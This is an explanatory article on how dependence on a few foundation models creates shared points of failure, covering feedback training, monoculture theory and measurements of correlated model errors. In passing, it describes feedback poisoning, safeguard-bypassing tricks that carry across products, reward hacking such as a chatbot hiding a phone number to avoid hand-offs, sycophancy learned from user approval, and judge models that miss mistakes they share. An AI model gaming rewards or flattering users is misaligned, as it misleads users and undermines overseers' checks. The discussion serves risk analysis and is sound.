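# Centralisation risks and the security of feedback in systems built on foundation models

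## How systems built on foundation models work and who controls them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one company trains on broad data and many others use as the base of their own products. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before it does any particular job. The company that trains or hosts the model is its provider, and an organisation that builds a product on it is a deployer. In many products the model runs only on the provider's servers, so the provider decides who may use it and when it changes. This arrangement is called centralised deployment.

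Suppose an insurer puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks it whether their home policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer wrote the web page and owns the policy documents, but it did not train the model that writes the answer and cannot look inside it.

### From the question to the answer

The question first reaches the insurer's software, which finds the customer's policy and selects the clauses on water damage. The software combines these with the question and with standing instructions, which the customer never sees, to keep to insurance, quote the policy and promise no payout. A filter may remove bank details. The software then sends the combined text to the provider through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider applies its own rules and filters, the model generates an answer piece by piece, and the answer returns by the same route. The computing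 often takes place in data centres owned by a third company, the cloud host.

| Layer | In the insurer's chatbot | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Chat window, policy lookup, hand-over to staff | The insurer |
| Instructions and filters | The insurer's standing instructions; the provider's usage rules and safety filters | Insurer and provider, each its own part |
| Model | The weights, meaning the numbers set in training that turn the bundle into an answer | The provider |
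| Cloud host | Servers, power, network | The host |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use a similar customer-service chatbot to argue that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. If the customer gets a wrong answer about the pipe, the insurer can check its instructions and its lookup but has to guess about the rest. The parts also affect one another. In a second, hypothetical case, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined information as a crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. This can happen without any single component malfunctioning. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Governance-Driven Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems*,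 divide such systems into orchestration, data and operation layers. They also find that responsibility is hard to trace, because every component has its own supplier and it is unclear who holds which decision rights. They propose a shared blockchain ledger to record what each part did. That might establish who was responsible for a bad answer, but the provider could still change the model.

"Central" here refers to control and has little to do with geography. McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025), in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, observe that the systems society now relies on for decisions run on computers all over the world but mostly belong to a few companies.

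The insurer could instead run its own copy of an open-weight model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models nobody outside the company can use, through hosted apps and APIs, to open-weight models that anyone can download. With its own copy, the insurer could keep one version for years, and no provider could switch it off. But it would have to install every fix itself, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once. It would also share any flaws in the weights with everyone else who downloaded them. Downloading the weights therefore ends the provider's control of the running copy, but many products still use the same model.

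### Four things that can fail at the centre

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines a single point of failure as a part of a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system. The model in a chatbot with no fallback clearly fits this definition. Whether a model is a single point of failure for a whole industry depends on how many firms use it and on what counts as failure, since at least four different things can go wrong.

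The simplest risk is an outage. If the provider's servers or its cloud host's servers go down, the chat window stops responding. Staff notice within minutes, and a contract with a second provider would help unless both providers rent from the same host. They might, because three companies control 67% of cloud computing services, according to Bengio's 2025 figures.

A failure of correctness is harder to notice. Suppose an update makes the model slightly worse at reading exclusions, so the chatbot starts telling people that a house left empty for two months is still covered. The answers still arrive on time and read well. Other insurers that use the model may get the same fault from the same update. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component. Bommasani and colleagues expected this, writing that all adapted models inherit a foundation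 model's flaws. Gradual release, in which a company sends a new version to a growing fraction of users, gives some protection if somebody notices the fault while the fraction is small.

Security failures involve an adversary. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, liken a foundation model to an operating system for the rest of AI. They count six problems of confidentiality (secrets leak out), three of integrity (someone tampers with the model's behaviour) and one of availability. An attack can therefore also cause an outage or a wrong answer. Security failures deserve their own category because attackers choose when to attack and which weakness to exploit, so a good record in ordinary use is poor evidence of safety. A trick that gets past the model's safeguards in one product may also work in every other product built on it.

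Control differs from the other risks because the system may be working exactly as its owner intends. The provider may raise its prices, narrow what the model will discuss, retire a version the insurer had tested, or cut off access, as with the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes a motive for cutting off access. Once a provider starts selling its own services to end customers, it may gain by denying access to the competitors that depend on it, which could make all of those businesses unviable. None of Jia and colleagues' headings really covers this case. Security analysis is usually done from the owner's point of view, but here the owner causes the problem.

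### How feedback travels back

Information also returns to the model through a feedback mechanism, which is the whole process of gathering reactions to the model's outputs, turning them into a training signal and using that signal to change the model. Bommasani and colleagues divided the life of a foundation model into five stages (data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment) and mentioned feedback in a footnote. Feedback has since become one of the main ways users shape a model, and somebody could also use it to tamper with the model.

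Some feedback is explicit, as when a customer who asked about a leaking pipe clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under the answer. Other feedback is implicit, such as whether the customer rephrases the question, gives up or asks for a human, or whether the user of a writing or programming tool keeps a suggested edit or deletes it. People may not think of these actions as feedback. Paid contractors also read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. They work from written guidelines and can take their time, while the customer with the leak has no guidelines and mostly wants good news.

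The provider filters feedback before it reaches the model. It typically removes duplicates, personal details and accounts that behave like bots, then decides how much each kind of signal counts. It turns the remaining feedback into a reward signal, a measure of how good an answer was. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more answers like those that scored well. The provider then tests the new version and releases it to every product that uses the model.

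The insurer's contract with the provider determines whether its customers contribute to this loop. Liu and colleagues list the ownership of outputs as unsettled, because users regard the text as the product of their instructions, while providers may want it for training. Even if the insurer opts out, the provider may also run a popular consumer chatbot on the same model, in which case clicks from people asking about recipes and homework influence how the insurer's chatbot talks to policyholders. The loop also increases concentration, since more users generate more data for retraining, which improves the model and attracts more users.

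### Preference training

A newly trained language model predicts likely text, which is only loosely related to being helpful. Preference training is the usual way to close some of that gap. It makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people, or models used in their place, have rated higher.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. In the first, the provider uses many thousands of human choices between answers to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. For example, a contractor might compare two replies about the burst pipe. Reply A is "Yes, burst pipes are covered." Reply B is "Usually, but your policy excludes homes left empty for more than 30 days. How long were you away?" The contractor prefers B, so training raises the number for B and lowers it for A. Over many such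 choices, the gap between two answers' numbers comes to roughly predict how often people would choose one over the other. In the second step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point, because training it to raise the score without limit tends to produce strange text that happens to score well.

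Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. The provider keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For each pair, training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the probabilities the frozen copy gives them. The adjustment is large when the model favours the rejected answer and small when it already favours the chosen one.

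Both methods need comparisons, but users of a live product mostly give single clicks. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can use these because it needs only one label, good or bad, for each answer. Training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, again relative to a frozen copy, and each change is measured against a baseline of how far the model has moved in general. The provider can weight good and bad labels differently, which is useful when one kind is scarce. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel the losses more.

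These differences affect the security of feedback. A reward model is a separate object, so a provider or an auditor can test it before it influences anything, for example by checking whether it scores a flattering wrong answer above a blunt right one. DPO and KTO have no such intermediate stage, so a bad label acts on the model's weights directly, and anyone checking has to examine either the labels or the finished model. KTO also suits the kind of data that anonymous members of the public can supply in bulk. All three methods learn what raters approved of, so if the raters had preferred reply A, each would have taught the model to leave out the exclusion.

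### Three sources of corruption

Outsiders can use feedback poisoning, which means submitting ratings or comparisons intended to change a model in their favour. A claims-management firm might open a few thousand accounts on the provider's consumer chatbot and approve every answer that tells people to hire a claims manager. If the filters miss the accounts and the effect survives training, the insurer's chatbot could start giving the same advice, even though nobody attacked the insurer.

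Honest users can skew a model's training through their feedback without meaning to. People tend to like answers that are confident, agreeable and on their side, and training on their approval can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of this problem. Bengio and colleagues consider RLHF effective for teaching beneficial behaviour but warn that over-optimising for human approval can make models sycophantic or deceptive. They also describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. The researchers chose warmth as the target, so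 the experiment doesn't show that user ratings push models towards it, but it suggests that if they do, standard benchmarks could miss the resulting loss of reliability.

The third source is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This can occur without ill will or biased raters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an aircraft-landing program that achieved a perfect score by producing huge forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. Suppose an insurer's reward counts a conversation as a success when the customer does not ask for a human. Answers that hide the telephone number, or that sound so final that people give up, would score very well.

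These problems can be hard to tell apart in the logs, because a thumbs-up from a fake account looks much like one from a pleased customer, but they need very different remedies. Identity checks may stop the claims firm but do nothing about flattery, and a badly chosen score can still be exploited even when all the ratings are genuine and come from careful people.

### Where the worry comes from

The argument about single points of failure is older than foundation models. In September 2003 seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper on Microsoft's dominance of the desktop. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, and worms such as Slammer had spread fast because nearly every machine they reached had the same vulnerabilities. *CyberInsecurity* distinguishes between redundancy and diversity,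 which are often confused. Redundancy, meaning having spares, works well against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach every spare. The paper argues that protection against such an attack requires diversity, meaning more than one kind of system. The trade association that published the paper had warned against Microsoft during the antitrust case, though it insisted that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently. The digital-rights group EDRi recorded that Daniel Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, dismissed him, saying he had released the paper without approval.

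In *Monoculture*, a printed exchange (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money and that no airline buys many types of aircraft just so that one design fault cannot ground the whole fleet. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), one of the original seven, still thought monoculture dangerous but conceded three flaws in the analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, which helps to explain why the Storm worm hit at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that amateurs look after. Third, two or three varieties provide hardly any diversity, and each adds weaknesses of its own.

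Only part of this applies to the insurer. The second point applies best, since a large provider can afford a security team that no insurer could match. The first seems weaker because, although deployers vary their instructions and filters, the underlying model is a single version controlled by one company, without the mix of unevenly updated machines that slowed the worms. Schneier's third point depends on whether models from different providers really fail differently.

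Bommasani and colleagues introduced the idea to AI in 2021 as homogenisation. They noted that almost all of the best language systems at the time were adapted from a few models, such as BERT and T5, so any improvement or bias in those models spread to the systems built on them. A companion piece, Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), called this a double-edged sword because making one model more robust benefits every product built on it, but that model is also a single point of failure that can harm them all.

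The *International AI Safety Reports*, which are advised by experts nominated by some 30 governments, discuss this concern. In the 2025 edition, Bengio treats it as a consequence of market concentration and warns that a flaw in a dominant model could cause simultaneous failures across finance, healthcare and other sectors. The 2026 edition moves it to a chapter on why AI risks are hard to manage. There, Bengio and colleagues state that widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. They also note that nobody knows all the applications a given model supports. Both editions summarise other people's research, which on this subject offered more scenarios than recorded disasters. The 2025 edition lists the lack of any established method for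 modelling how a failure in one widely used model would spread as a key gap in the evidence.

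## Formal models of failure when many systems share one model

Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they run on separate models whose failures are unrelated, an average of one product fails per day. If they all run on the same model and fail exactly when it does, the average is still one, but all 100 fail together on about 1% of days and none fail on the others.

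| On a given day | 100 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one product fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | Under one in ten million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

When systems share a model, failures occur on fewer days, but all the systems fail together. If each failure costs the system's owner £10,000 regardless of what happens to the other systems, the average loss is the same in both columns. The average loss is higher with a shared model when simultaneous failures make one another more costly, for example because customers of a broken service can't switch to a competitor that is also broken.

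### The beta-factor model

Most real systems fall somewhere between the two columns. Reliability engineers have a simple way of describing the middle ground, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which the nuclear industry did much to develop. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits each component's failures into a fraction β that strikes every component at once and a remainder that strikes each one independently. If each of n systems fails with probability p, then

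P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Suppose the insurer pays for a second provider as a fallback, each provider fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that takes down both. The probability that both fail from a common cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability that both fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. The fallback still helps a great deal, since one provider alone would fail with probability 0.01. But the total is about eleven times the 0.0001 that the insurer would get by multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes the providers fail independently.

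Adding a third provider would lower the figure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because extra providers don't reduce the common part. Halving β instead would lower it to 0.0006. *CyberInsecurity* draws the same distinction between redundancy (adding providers) and diversity (lowering β).

To reduce β, an engineer has to know what the components have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is the shared property that exposes several components to it, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. For example, two AI providers might rent from the same cloud host or train on much of the same text. An estimate of β should include events like the overlapping outages of September 2026, provided they had a common cause.

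β is difficult to estimate. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, engineers answer 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training, then convert the score into a β of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. The 10% in the insurer's example is therefore at the top of the range for well-understood hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody explains the scores. For foundation models, the nearest substitute is the measured correlation between different models' errors, which measures shared wrong answers on test questions, not shared breakdowns in service.

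Nuclear regulators are cautious about common-cause failures even though they have decades of records. A risk handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that components from different manufacturers do not necessarily have different designs. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, for example, motor-driven and turbine-driven backup pumps both failed because of the same sort of packing. But only about 10% of 341 common-cause events recorded between 1989 and 2021 involved similar components in different reactor units, so separation does seem to weaken the coupling between failures. The handbook adds that a design flaw with very strong coupling will look weakly coupled in the statistics if it has rarely occurred. That caution applies even more to foundation models, which are a much newer technology.

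The formula simplifies by assuming that a common cause makes every component fail, so having three systems vote gives no protection against common causes. But a bad model update might impair the reading of insurance exclusions without affecting recipe suggestions, and treating it as a total failure would overstate its effect. β also depends on the type of failure. For two chatbots on the same model, it is close to 1 when the model's servers go down and close to 0 when one deployer writes bad instructions.

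### Why firms may choose a shared algorithm that leaves them worse off

In the beta-factor model, sharing does harm only when something breaks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also do harm when everything is working normally.

In this model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that neither firm can see. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate than either human. The two humans make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

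A small case shows the trap. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard distribution in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Let each wrong pair multiply a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a human and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. Averaged over who hires first, a firm can expect to hire someone of the following value:

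| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.236 | 1.277 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.229 | 1.241 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both use it. Their hires are then worth 1.236 each on average, compared with 1.241 if both had kept their own evaluators. The firm that hires first gains 0.043 from the algorithm's better ranking, but the firm that hires second loses 0.054 because it must take the runner-up from the same ranking, whose errors have already affected the first choice. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent assessment.

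The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate on that ranking. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates behind.

U_A and U_H are the expected values of the first hire when the first firm uses the algorithm or a human evaluator, respectively. U_AH is the expected value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second a human, and U_AA and U_HH are defined similarly. If the algorithm starts exactly as accurate as the humans and gradually improves, a firm whose rival uses it at first prefers its own evaluator, but prefers the algorithm once it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent,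 so U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH. The left side is the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. This is less than U_H + U_HH, the total with two human evaluators, because the condition about weaker rivals implies that U_HH > U_AH. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than with two humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

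The loss from sharing an algorithm tends to be small in the cases computed. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, one case had a loss of about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the firms got about 0.551 each with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is much better than the humans, the firms are right to share it. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard ranking distribution, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of error, a firm can even gain by using the same list as its rival. A loss this small would be very hard to notice, since no outage or scandal draws attention to it.

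Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. The proof compares the candidates hired under the best arrangement with those hired when each firm chooses for itself and none can gain by switching rankings. If at least half of the best arrangement's value lies in candidates whom other firms have already hired, the firms have already secured half. Otherwise, most of that value was still available, and firms could have reached it by switching rankings. Since no firm gains by switching, their current hires must already be worth at least that much.

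A guarantee of half is fairly loose, although no better one holds in general. It also requires that each ranking be more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as rankings depart from this condition and disappears if they can depart from it without limit. A consistent prejudice against some kind of candidate is one such departure, so the theorem offers the least assurance about the shared flaws that cause the most concern.

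### Whether a shared model excludes more people

Many critics care less about the firms than about the applicant whom one algorithm rejects everywhere. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this with many firms and many applicants, who also choose among the firms that want them. Peng and Garg's main observation about exclusion is that if 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

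The choice of system affects which 500 applicants are hired. When firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one score above the common hiring bar, so their highest score decides the outcome. Peng and Garg proved that as the number of firms grows, independent judgement selects the best applicants almost perfectly, even if each firm's judgement is poor, as long as extreme errors are rare enough. A shared algorithm gives each applicant a single score, so some strong applicants miss out and some weak ones get in. But applicants who clear the bar do so at every firm and can take the job they most want. Independent judgement also favours people who can send many applications, much more than a shared score does.

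The fixed number of jobs is a simplification. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, consider firms that all interview the same top-scoring applicants, which wastes interviews and may leave searches unfinished. The paper finds that firms could recover much of the loss by choosing strategically from the list of applicants.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) built on these results to defend monoculture more generally. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 model, which helped to start the worry about monoculture. Their reply to the exclusion objection uses three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 choosing first. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely. With one shared algorithm, C is left out in the two of the six possible rankings that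 put C last, a chance of one in three.

With two algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C is left out in six pairs where Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its rankings). C is also left out in six pairs where Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C. The total is 12 pairs of 36, or again one in three. The second algorithm doesn't improve C's odds because it gives A and B a second chance as well.

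The effect on groups is more complicated. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, one shared algorithm seems far more likely to be prejudiced against a group than 90 separate algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can lose out under many algorithms without coming last in any. A candidate whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets no job if each firm hires a different first choice. Sharing one algorithm is worse if every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom. If none does, a single algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either assumption is more realistic, and add that discrimination is easier to detect when one ranking explains all the outcomes.

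Firms that use different algorithms can still reject the same person year after year, even if their rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each firm hires its top choice. The firms hire A and C. If both algorithms reverse their rankings the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is unemployed again. If the firms instead shared one algorithm and its bottom choice changed, they would at least leave out someone new.

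One objection about agency is that a shared algorithm may leave people too little room to improve their chances. The opposite objection is that it may give them one big target to game. Hedden and Raghavan reply to the first that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that the extra room people get from many algorithms often favours those with the money and time to use it. As for gaming, an algorithm that averages many different assessments is harder to fool with a trick that works on only one of them.

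Hedden and Raghavan do accept that monoculture loses information. Several independent evaluators together know more than one evaluator of the same quality, though the advantage is smaller if they share the same biases. A shared system may also stop learning about options it has rejected. To test this, Hedden and Raghavan modelled people who repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. When everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can make everyone abandon the better option. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make that mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan proved that over a long enough period the shared record is more likely to mislead. In practice, large platforms deliberately try out uncertain options, which reduces the problem. The result is also relevant to feedback, since users cannot rate answers that a model has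 stopped giving.

Hedden and Raghavan's remedy is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many judgements. They simulated 1,000 candidates and gave each firm a noisy estimate of every candidate's value. An ensemble that averaged all the estimates chose the best candidates, independent firms did almost as well, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate did worst. In a second set of simulations, with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, the ensemble lost far less value over time than either alternative. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building an ensemble may be impractical, because it would require collecting every hiring manager's opinion, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

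### From hiring to security

Much of this defence depends on jobs being limited in number and on nobody holding two of them. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that one actor could win all the film awards, so award juries with a shared ranking would probably exclude more people. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

Security failures are like the film awards in that one success does not use anything up, so an attacker who gets a trick past one chatbot's safeguards can try it on the next. The count of 12 in 36 depended on one candidate's success being another's failure, but a breach at one insurer does not protect its competitors. Peng and Garg's fixed total therefore does not apply here. Neither does the guarantee that firms achieve at least half of the possible value, because its proof uses the movement of valuable candidates from one firm to another.

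The arithmetic of shared failure does apply to foundation models, and it sometimes favours sharing one. An attacker who wants to break into any one of 100 products has a 63% chance if each fails independently with probability 1%, but only a 1% chance if they all fail together or not at all. A company that handles the same sensitive data through several products might reasonably prefer one good model to several. Independence helps when a system stays safe as long as one part works, as when a second model checks the first model's answers.

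However, an attacker may be able to raise the 1%. Suppose that finding a working attack costs £50,000 and each compromised product is worth £2,000 to the attacker. Attacking one product with its own model would lose money, but if 100 products share a model, the same work brings in £200,000. Sharing a model therefore gives attackers more reason to target it, but also gives its provider more money and more reason to defend it. None of the hiring models includes an attacker, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

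Part of Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument still applies, in a different form, when products aren't competing for the same scarce thing. A deployer that picks the most capable model gets the benefit itself, while the added risk of a simultaneous failure falls partly on everyone else. Each deployer could therefore rationally join the largest provider even if all of them would prefer a more varied market. But their theorem depends on a runner-up mechanism that has no counterpart in this setting, so this version would need its own proof and its own estimate of the loss.

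Combining three providers' models in an ensemble could improve the insurer's answers, but the service that combines them becomes a new single point of failure. To match Peng and Garg's result, Hedden and Raghavan describe an ensemble that gives each candidate the highest score from any component. This works well when errors are accidental, but it lets an attacker push any candidate through by corrupting just one component. Averaging the scores limits the damage, and using the median of three scores means the attacker has to corrupt two components.

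### How far training can remove shared errors

If diversity is valuable, a provider might try to create it by training several models instead of one. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when that can succeed. They consider k models that each give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to approve a loan, and study the probability that all k are wrong about the same person, which they call the conjunctive error. Applicants don't compete for a fixed number of loans, so this setting is closer to security than the hiring models are.

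If k models each have their own independent data, and each would be wrong about a given person with probability q, all k are wrong with probability q^k. How close one can get to this with a single dataset depends on where the errors come from.

Some joint errors come from the data. If a group of creditworthy people makes up one in 1,000 of the population, there is a 37% chance that a dataset of 1,000 people contains nobody from the group. All k models may then reject the group's members, however large k is, because nothing in the data distinguishes these people from bad risks. Five times as much data reduces the chance of missing the group to below 1%, and seven times as much reduces it to about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, pushing the chance of a joint error down to γ requires the amount of data to grow in proportion to log(1/γ), whatever the training method.

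Other errors come from randomness in training, such as the order in which a program processes examples. Retraining on the same data with fresh random choices does help with these errors. The guarantee uses a quantity ρ, which limits how often two models trained with the same random choices on different samples disagree about a given person. With probability at least 1 − √ρ over the draw of the data, the chance that all k models are wrong about that person is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. For q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the chance that three models are all wrong is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of possible datasets, but the bound may not hold for the others.

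A stability requirement produces diversity because, if a model's answer hardly depends on which sample it saw, its mistakes must come mainly from its random choices, and new random choices can undo them. But methods with this kind of stability need a lot of data. When only a few models are wanted, Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing a larger dataset among them. They also use an earlier result to show that, in some settings, two models trained on separate halves of the data make fewer joint errors than the usual bound for one model trained on all of it and used twice.

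Cohen and colleagues include a short analysis of shared pretrained components, which is the part of their paper most relevant to products built on foundation models. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes any product built on it wrong about a certain customer half the time, while the other nine never cause this mistake. A single product is then wrong 5% of the time on average. Two products on separately trained base models are both wrong 0.25% of the time. Two products on the same base model are both wrong 2.5% of the time, ten times as often, even with independent fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a model to one job). The paper concludes that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot in the base model.

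The theorems cover yes-or-no decisions and data drawn honestly at random. Cohen and colleagues did not model generated text or deliberate tampering. Still, the distinction between the two sources of error suggests that varying the random choices in training may not protect against poisoned feedback. If a provider trains five models on the same ratings, any false ratings are in the data all five share, so there is no obvious reason to expect any of them to be unaffected.

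## Measurements of whether different models make the same mistakes

If the insurer pays for a second AI provider, its chatbot can keep running when the first provider's servers fail. But the second model will catch the first one's mistakes about burst pipes only if the two tend to be wrong about different things. Researchers test for this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. They focus on errors because two good models agree most of the time just by both being right.

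### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used existing answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Hugging Face, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, where each question has only three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

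They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairings, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A deployer that bought both models to make their errors independent would have gained almost no independence.

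A regression then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement on wrong answers when the other features stay fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

A model one standard deviation above average is better than roughly five in six of the others. On HELM, then, two models this strong from different companies share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. This is a problem for the insurer, which would naturally choose the best model from each of two providers.

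These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose each of the insurer's two models is wrong on 10% of questions. Both could be wrong on 1% of questions, if their errors were independent, or on nearly 10%, and in either case they might choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions. The 60% figure is therefore not an estimate of β, the share of failures that affect every component at once.

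Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers all the questions. It starts from the agreement one would expect between two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The simplest measure of similarity compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match in this way on 82% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated. If they match on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to every option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from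 other developers in its band. On both tests, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues did not establish what causes it.

### Models that mark other models' work

Providers increasingly use one model, called a judge, to score another model's answers in testing and in preference training. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it scores will mark that mistake as correct.

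Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own answers were wrong.

In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across the judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Part of that is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate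 judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if that company's model makes similar mistakes.

Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before this training.

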